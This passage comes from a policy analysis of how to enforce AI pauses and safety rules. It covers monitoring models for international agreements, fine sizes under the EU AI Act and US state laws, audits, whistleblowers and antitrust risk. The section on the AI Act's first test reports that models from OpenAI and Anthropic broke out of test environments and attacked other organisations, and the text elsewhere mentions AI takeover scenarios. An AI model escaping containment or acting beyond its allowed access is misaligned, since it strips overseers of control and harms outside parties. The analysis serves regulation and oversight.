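Each month that the leader takes to restart its programme shortens the window by a month and the life of the agreement by about four months. This strengthens the case for keeping research teams and data centres on standby.

The last change in the table, matched safety research, makes the pause more valuable. If the agreement commits the follower to doing as much safety research as the leader, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying that reduction to the risk in the payoffs raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then gain less from cheating and are willing to spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the date still improves as long as this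 raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

A harsher penalty would also help. If a caught cheat ended up with nothing, instead of the 1.0 it gets from the race, the required chance of detection would drop to 22 percent and the shortest workable window to 4.4 months. By Gan's catch-up times, the agreement would then last until about month 30, if the cheat believed the penalty would be imposed.

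Making copying harder lengthens the window from the start. When Gan halves the rate at which the follower copies the leader, catching up takes 14.9 months. Plan A would make copying easier, because it makes AI research public. This should make violations easier to spot, but as Forethought points out, it also lets China catch up on algorithms.

### Closer rivals have less time

The main example assumes a follower that relies on copying. Gan also tries followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research.

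| Follower's research speed compared with the leader's | Window at the start (months) | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 100%, with no copying | 4.4 | It can't start |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the main example does. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and an agreement could at least begin.

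The six-month lag looks about right so far. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. A cheat could also start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best of these have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

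If the two countries are equally capable, a cheat is ahead as soon as it starts, so the window depends on how big a lead it needs before the other side can no longer respond. Call this decisive lead Δ, measured in months of full-speed progress, and let γ be the monthly growth rate of research speed. Then d months into the pause, the window is

w = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)].

It equals Δ at the start and shrinks towards zero. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at a unit cost of 27. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8.

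The result of this formula also depends heavily on γ, and Gan's assumption that chips double every six months is on the fast side. That is fourfold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the amount installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Plan A would slow growth much more. Forethought quotes its growth from 2034 to 2040 as 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or between 1.3-fold and twofold.

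The table applies Gan's formula to these rates, for equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Last date |
|---|---|
| 4-fold (Gan's assumption) | Month 12.4 |
| 3-fold (the world in 2025) | Month 14.8 |
| 2-fold (Plan A, fastest) | Month 22 |
| 1.3-fold (Plan A, slowest) | Month 60 |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. With these payoffs, it would barely last that long at the slowest rate and would end well before then at the fastest.

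If the countries stopped adding chips, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. But Forethought points out that under Plan A, researchers would keep inventing algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would accumulate, and a country that cheated could adopt them all at once. Gan's model doesn't include this buildup, so it probably overstates how long the window would stay open under a plan like that.

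### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

At the deterrence threshold, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. That is fine if the threat always deters cheating, but if it can fail, the countries will also want to know how likely they are to stop an attempt.

To keep the chance of a successful breakout at or below b, they need e^(−mw) ≤ b, or m ≥ ln(1/b)/w. The table uses the 12-month window and the unit cost of 27.

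| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Monitoring needed | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (deterrence threshold) | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 |
| 1% | 0.384 | 10.36 |

The pause is worth only 1.5 more than the race, so the countries can't afford even the 50 percent standard. If they spent everything they gained from the pause on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still have a 51 percent chance of success. They could afford the 10 percent standard if monitoring cost less than 7.8 a unit, under a third of Gan's figure. That standard also gets more expensive as the window shrinks, and by month 24 it would cost each country 10.8.

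The value of stricter monitoring depends on how likely the governments are to cheat. If there is a 5 percent chance that one of them cheats despite the threat, the chance of a successful breakout is 3.4 percent with the cheapest monitoring and 0.5 percent with the 10 percent standard. A 3.4 percent chance would be excellent for a treaty on fishing quotas, but whether it is acceptable for a pause in AI development depends on what the cheat would do with its lead.

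### Where the payoffs come from

Gan builds the four payoffs from guesses about what governments want. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both countries do the same thing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

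- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- D = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the unit cost of 27 is also a guess, so the dates illustrate how the model works and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Some of the guesses affect the dates considerably. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race and the follower 45 percent, the follower has less to gain from pausing, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to 10.8. With a 60–40 split, it moves to month 2.9. But if AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from automating coding to surpassing top experts, the date barely changes.

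The monitoring needed, m, rises with the prize for cheating, but more slowly than one might expect, because it depends on the logarithm of the temptation. If uncaught cheating were worth 100, as in the example of a violation that wins everything, the countries would need about 11 times as much monitoring as when it is worth 3.2. At 27 a unit, that would cost each country 9.4, so they wouldn't sign. They would sign only if monitoring cost about a sixth as much.

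### Mistakes, secrets and hiding places

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse a country that complied. The earlier calculation used a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, which raised the required chance of detection to 39 percent. The same chance of a false alarm also reduces what the countries will pay for monitoring. The shortest workable window becomes 9.8 months, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to about month 8.

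The model's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out Coe and Vaynman's main worry, that inspections reveal secrets. If each country also lost 0.5 in secrets by letting inspectors in at all, only 1.0 would be left to spend on monitoring, and the agreement would fail shortly before month 6.

The formula for p also implies that inspectors can get as close to certain detection as they like by spending more. This is doubtful if a project can hide where nobody is allowed to look. Suppose that two in five secret projects leave nothing for inspectors to find, and a cheat can't tell in advance whether its own project is one of them. Then p can never exceed 60 percent. Deterrence still needs a p of only 32 percent, but reaching it now takes an m of 0.063, more than the countries will pay even at the start. No budget could meet the 10 percent standard.

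Gan also leaves out impatience and the chance of a catastrophe before the contest ends. Both would make a late discovery hurt a cheat less, so the dates are the latest possible for the chosen payoffs. However, the model covers only one review period at a time, which makes the dates earlier because it ignores the deterrent effect of losing later cooperation.

### Is overtaking the leader decisive?

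The window closes when the follower passes the leader's frozen position. The follower may still lose after that, although Gan treats passing the leader as a victory. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start and the leader doesn't react until the pause ends in month 36. The follower gets ahead but then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts, overtakes it, and in month 39.6 becomes the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

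So if all that matters is who gets there first, the follower gained nothing by this cheating. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because it can use its better AI for cyberattacks or to protect its project before the leader responds. The AI Futures Project estimated, as reported earlier, that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is compatible with Gan's 12 months, because a decisive advantage means dominating everyone else, while Gan's figure is only for catching up with a rival that has stopped advancing.

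The case differs when the leader cheats, because it needs only to extend its existing lead. Gan simply assumes a 12-month window for the leader. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the leader becomes the harder country to deter, and the last date moves to month 12.4.

### Doubts about the rival

Racing remains an equilibrium even with enough monitoring to sustain a pause. With m at 0.032, a country that complies while its rival cheats has a 32 percent chance of finding out in time and getting 1.0, and otherwise gets 0.6. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.73, compared with 1.0 if it also cheats.

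This makes the minimum level of monitoring a rather bad choice in practice. When m is exactly 0.032, a country that is certain its rival will comply gets the same from cheating as from complying, and with any doubt it does better by cheating. Raising m to 0.045 makes complying the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is at least 52 percent likely to comply. At that level, monitoring takes 1.2 from each country's payoff and leaves it less than 0.3 of the gain from the pause.

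### When the race is too dangerous to rejoin

All of this depends on the threat to restart, which is credible in the example because D (1.0) is greater than S (0.6).

D falls as the race gets more dangerous and, with the other values unchanged, drops below S once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53 percent. The country that caught the cheat would then rather let it win than join the race and double the number of countries taking the risk. A cheat that understands this can expect a payoff of 3.2 whether or not inspectors find anything, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

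Gan runs into this problem when using the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The group assumes, for the sake of example, a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over if American companies go at full speed. In Gan's simulation of two racing countries, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent, compared with 2.3 percent if both comply with a 36-month pause. Despite this benefit, neither country would at first enforce the pause by racing. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race survivable enough. By month 10.4, the window is too short. For the first six months, the countries would need some other penalty, preferably one that doesn't add to the danger, such as switching off the cheating country's chips.

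A much safer technology doesn't solve the problem either. If going at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, a race between the two countries carries 28 percent, and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the pause prevents less harm, so the countries will pay less to monitor it. The agreement can hold for only about three days at Gan's unit cost, and for 5.3 months at half that cost.

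## Can penalties hold AI companies to shared safety rules?

A government can take a company to court, whereas states have to punish each other. The company can't retaliate with military force, and collecting a fine costs the government little, so the threat of a penalty is usually credible. But the maximum fines in current AI laws may be too small to deter any company.

### Fines and what a company could gain

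The EU's AI Act allows the largest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American states allow much smaller fines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, caps the fine at $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *§ 1427. Violations*, 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect the same day has the same limits as New York's (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

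The Californian and New York fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The table shows how long that company, and a hypothetical one with $20 billion in annual revenue, would take to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | $500 million a year | $20 billion a year |
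|---|---|---|
| $1 million (all three states, first violation) | 18 hours | 26 minutes |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 2.2 days | 1.3 hours |
| 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (EU) | At least 11 days | 11 days |

Suppose a company skips some promised safety tests and releases a model a month early, which raises its revenue by 10 percent for that month. Ignoring expenses, it gains about 0.8 percent of a year's revenue, or $4.2 million for the smaller company and $167 million for the larger one. If it keeps this gain when caught, the loss L is just the fine. The EU's maximum fine would then deter either company if the chance of detection were at least 28 percent. A $1 million fine would deter neither, even if detection were certain. If cheating put a company six months ahead, it would gain 5 percent of a year's revenue, and even certain detection would not make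 the EU's maximum fine a deterrent.

A company may lose more than the fine. One episode can involve several violations, customers may leave, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost more than six times the maximum fine.

Lawmakers in California and New York considered larger fines than they enacted. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments to SB 53. New York made the same cut for first violations and reduced the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the example, even a $30 million fine would not have deterred the larger company.

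A company can also avoid some violations by promising less. The state laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers face fines if they don't follow it, but each company writes its own. A company can often rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient, though in California it has to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

### The first test of the AI Act

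The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The first big test of that power came from incidents that AI companies disclosed themselves. That summer, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked other organisations.

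The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not opened a formal case or imposed a fine.

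The EU may not be able to impose a fine, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that some lawyers dispute that the law reaches so far. If they are right, a company may face no fine for some of its most dangerous work until it releases the model.

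### Fines that discourage joining

Companies can sometimes avoid shared safety rules by rejecting a voluntary code or by not offering a model in a country with strict rules. As with treaties, the risk of a wrongful penalty may discourage them from joining, and a larger fine makes that risk worse.

Suppose joining is worth V to a company after the expense of following the rules, perhaps because customers trust members more. Breaking the rules secretly would gain it a further g. Inspectors fine a cheat with probability p and a complying company with probability w. If the fine is F, the company prefers complying to cheating when (p − w) × F ≥ g, and it prefers joining to staying out when w × F ≤ V. The fine therefore has to satisfy

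**g/(p − w) ≤ F ≤ V/w**.

The table uses a gain from cheating of $300 million and a value of joining of $200 million.

| Chance of fining a cheat (p) | Chance of fining a complying company (w) | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine the company will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $667 million | $4 billion |
| 20% | 5% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | 1% | $612 million | $20 billion |

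In the third row, any fine large enough to deter cheating would also keep the company from joining the scheme. Raising p reduces the fine needed to deter cheating without making the scheme less attractive. Lowering w also reduces the fine needed, and it makes the scheme more attractive. A workable fine exists only if p/w is at least 1 + g/V, so in this example inspectors must be at least 2.5 times as likely to fine a company that cheated as one that complied.

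Joining may also be worth more when more rivals join. Suppose membership is worth $500 million if the whole industry takes part and proportionally less otherwise. Suppose also that following the rules costs $100 million. With a 5 percent chance of a wrongful fine of $1 billion, a company will join if it expects members to make up at least 30 percent of the industry. If the fine is $3 billion, that threshold rises to 50 percent, and companies waiting for each other to join may never do so.

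### Punishments and rewards in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties with an evolutionary model in which AI developers copy rivals that are doing better. Two teams race for a large prize. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs money and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps in the main example. If an unsafe team wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability r.

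Two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability r. They do better than two safe teams if 1.5 × (1 − r) is more than 1, which means r is below 33 percent. But a single unsafe team beats a safe rival to the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads whenever r is below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, most teams work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely.

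Safe teams can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but this slows the punisher too. When r is between 33 and 78 percent, punishment generally reduces unsafe work, and severe punishment can do so even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. When r is below 33 percent, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little does harm in the model, because it discourages risks that are worth taking.

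Safe teams can instead reward each other with help that speeds up their work. Rewards usually reduce unsafe work less than punishments do, but they don't suppress useful development when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high.

Their model also suggests a problem with fines based on revenue. Confiscating an unsafe team's income whenever it is caught makes little difference to the results, because in the main example a team earns at most 2.4 per round during the race, while the prize is 10,000. Losing 3 percent of this year's revenue may matter just as little to a company that expects AI to increase its revenue many times over.

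A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models teams that can choose whether to pledge to work safely. Only teams that break a pledge can be punished. Teams that keep their pledges work unsafely against a rival that refuses to make one, so the rival can't take advantage of them by refusing. Compared with punishment alone, pledges reduced unsafe work in the middle range of risk. When the risk was low, teams didn't make pledges. Teams that broke their pledges survived only where punishing them was inefficient. The American state laws similarly fine companies for breaking their own promises, although large developers can't refuse to publish a framework.

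The models of Han and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, which seriously limits their use for the most dangerous AI. At a risk of 30 percent, unsafe work is better for everyone under their formula, but safe work would be better if each disaster also did outsiders harm worth more than about a ninth of the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models of AI races mostly assume that the winner takes everything and leave out the social setting, such as what users expect. *Trust or Check?* (2026) does include users, who decide whether to rely on a developer, and also finds that weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist.

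*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played a simplified version of this kind of race. Unsafe choices increased a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum that varied between groups. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, but they were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that companies may care more about whether rivals go unpunished for breaking the rules than about the size of the penalty.

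### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

Regulators rely heavily on companies to report their own accidents. California gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California's definition is narrow, however, and mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. An AI that escaped from a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone would probably not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

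Illinois will also require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors will check whether they are following the law's rules on frameworks, and developers will have to publish the findings. But developers may first redact trade secrets and security details, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. A yearly audit may also come too late to stop a violation that takes a month.

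The developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

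Employees may know about a violation long before an auditor does. California bars AI developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but only if those employees work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. Illinois has similar protections, while the RAISE Act has none.

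Money might make up for a whistleblower's damaged career, which protection from retaliation doesn't do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

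Small fines would limit the rewards for informers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays its informers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. At that rate, the reward for a maximum first fine under the state laws would be between $100,000 and $300,000. An AI researcher could lose more than that in a year out of work. Ten percent of the EU's maximum fine for the company with $20 billion in revenue would be $60 million.

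### Leniency for those who confess

A company that discovers its own violation can stay silent and hope regulators don't find out. If the chance that they do is 20 percent and the fine is the same either way, confessing makes the expected fine five times larger. To make confession worthwhile, regulators would have to cut the fine by at least 80 percent. A discount of exactly 80 percent would leave the expected fine unchanged, so it wouldn't encourage violations, and regulators would learn about them sooner. The European Commission faces a similar choice with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heavy fines for incidents that the two companies disclosed could lead other companies to disclose less.

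Leniency can do more when several companies break a rule together, as in a cartel. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically spared the first company to report a cartel from criminal prosecution, if it comes forward before an investigation begins and meets certain conditions. Suppose two companies each gain 20 from a secret pact, face a fine of 100, and have a 10 percent chance of being caught. The expected fine is 10, so the pact is profitable. If each also expects a 20 percent chance that its partner will confess, the expected fine rises to 28, which exceeds the gain.

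Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred the effect of the American leniency programme from how the number of discoveries changed over time. He estimated that the programme reduced the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent and increased the rate of detection by 62 percent, though these figures depend on his model of how cartels behave.

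Researchers can observe every cartel in a laboratory experiment. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that when the first player to report a cartel escaped the fine, large fines deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of finding one on their own. Players feared that their partners would turn them in. But in an earlier experiment by the same team, such leniency made the cartels that did form more stable. When whistleblowers also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

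An AI company that secretly skips its safety tests may have no partner who could report it. So leniency for the first to confess would help more if it also covered suppliers, cloud providers and individual managers who knew about the violation.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support developing tools for an international slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

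Six days after Amodei's proposal, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they competed, which makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint," not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

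The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't merely express similar opinions in public. If the companies did agree, good intentions may not be enough to defend the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

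Private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose AI companies made a safety pact to slow down, and this reduced the value of 10 million $20-a-month subscriptions by a tenth for a year. Subscribers would lose $240 million and could sue for $720 million. Even a 5 percent chance of paying that would cost a company in the pact $36 million on average, which is 36 times the maximum fine for a first violation of its own safety framework.

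The legal risk also weakens enforcement within a pact. To enforce their rules, the companies would have to share information about their plans and punish any company that went too fast, much as price-fixing cartels do. An American court wouldn't enforce an agreement that broke antitrust law. If prosecutors treated the pact as a criminal cartel, the leniency programme would reward the first member to report the others.

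Amodei anticipated the problem and suggested that the government either mediate the talks or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but said that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law to start work on this. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

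An antitrust waiver limited to conversations would let companies compare safety methods, but it might not cover a promise to slow down or a penalty for breaking one. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with each other. It could also protect people outside the industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates a company's wish to beat its rivals from its neglect of the harm a disaster would do to others. A pact between companies addresses mainly the rivalry, so its members could still choose a pace that was too dangerous for everyone else.
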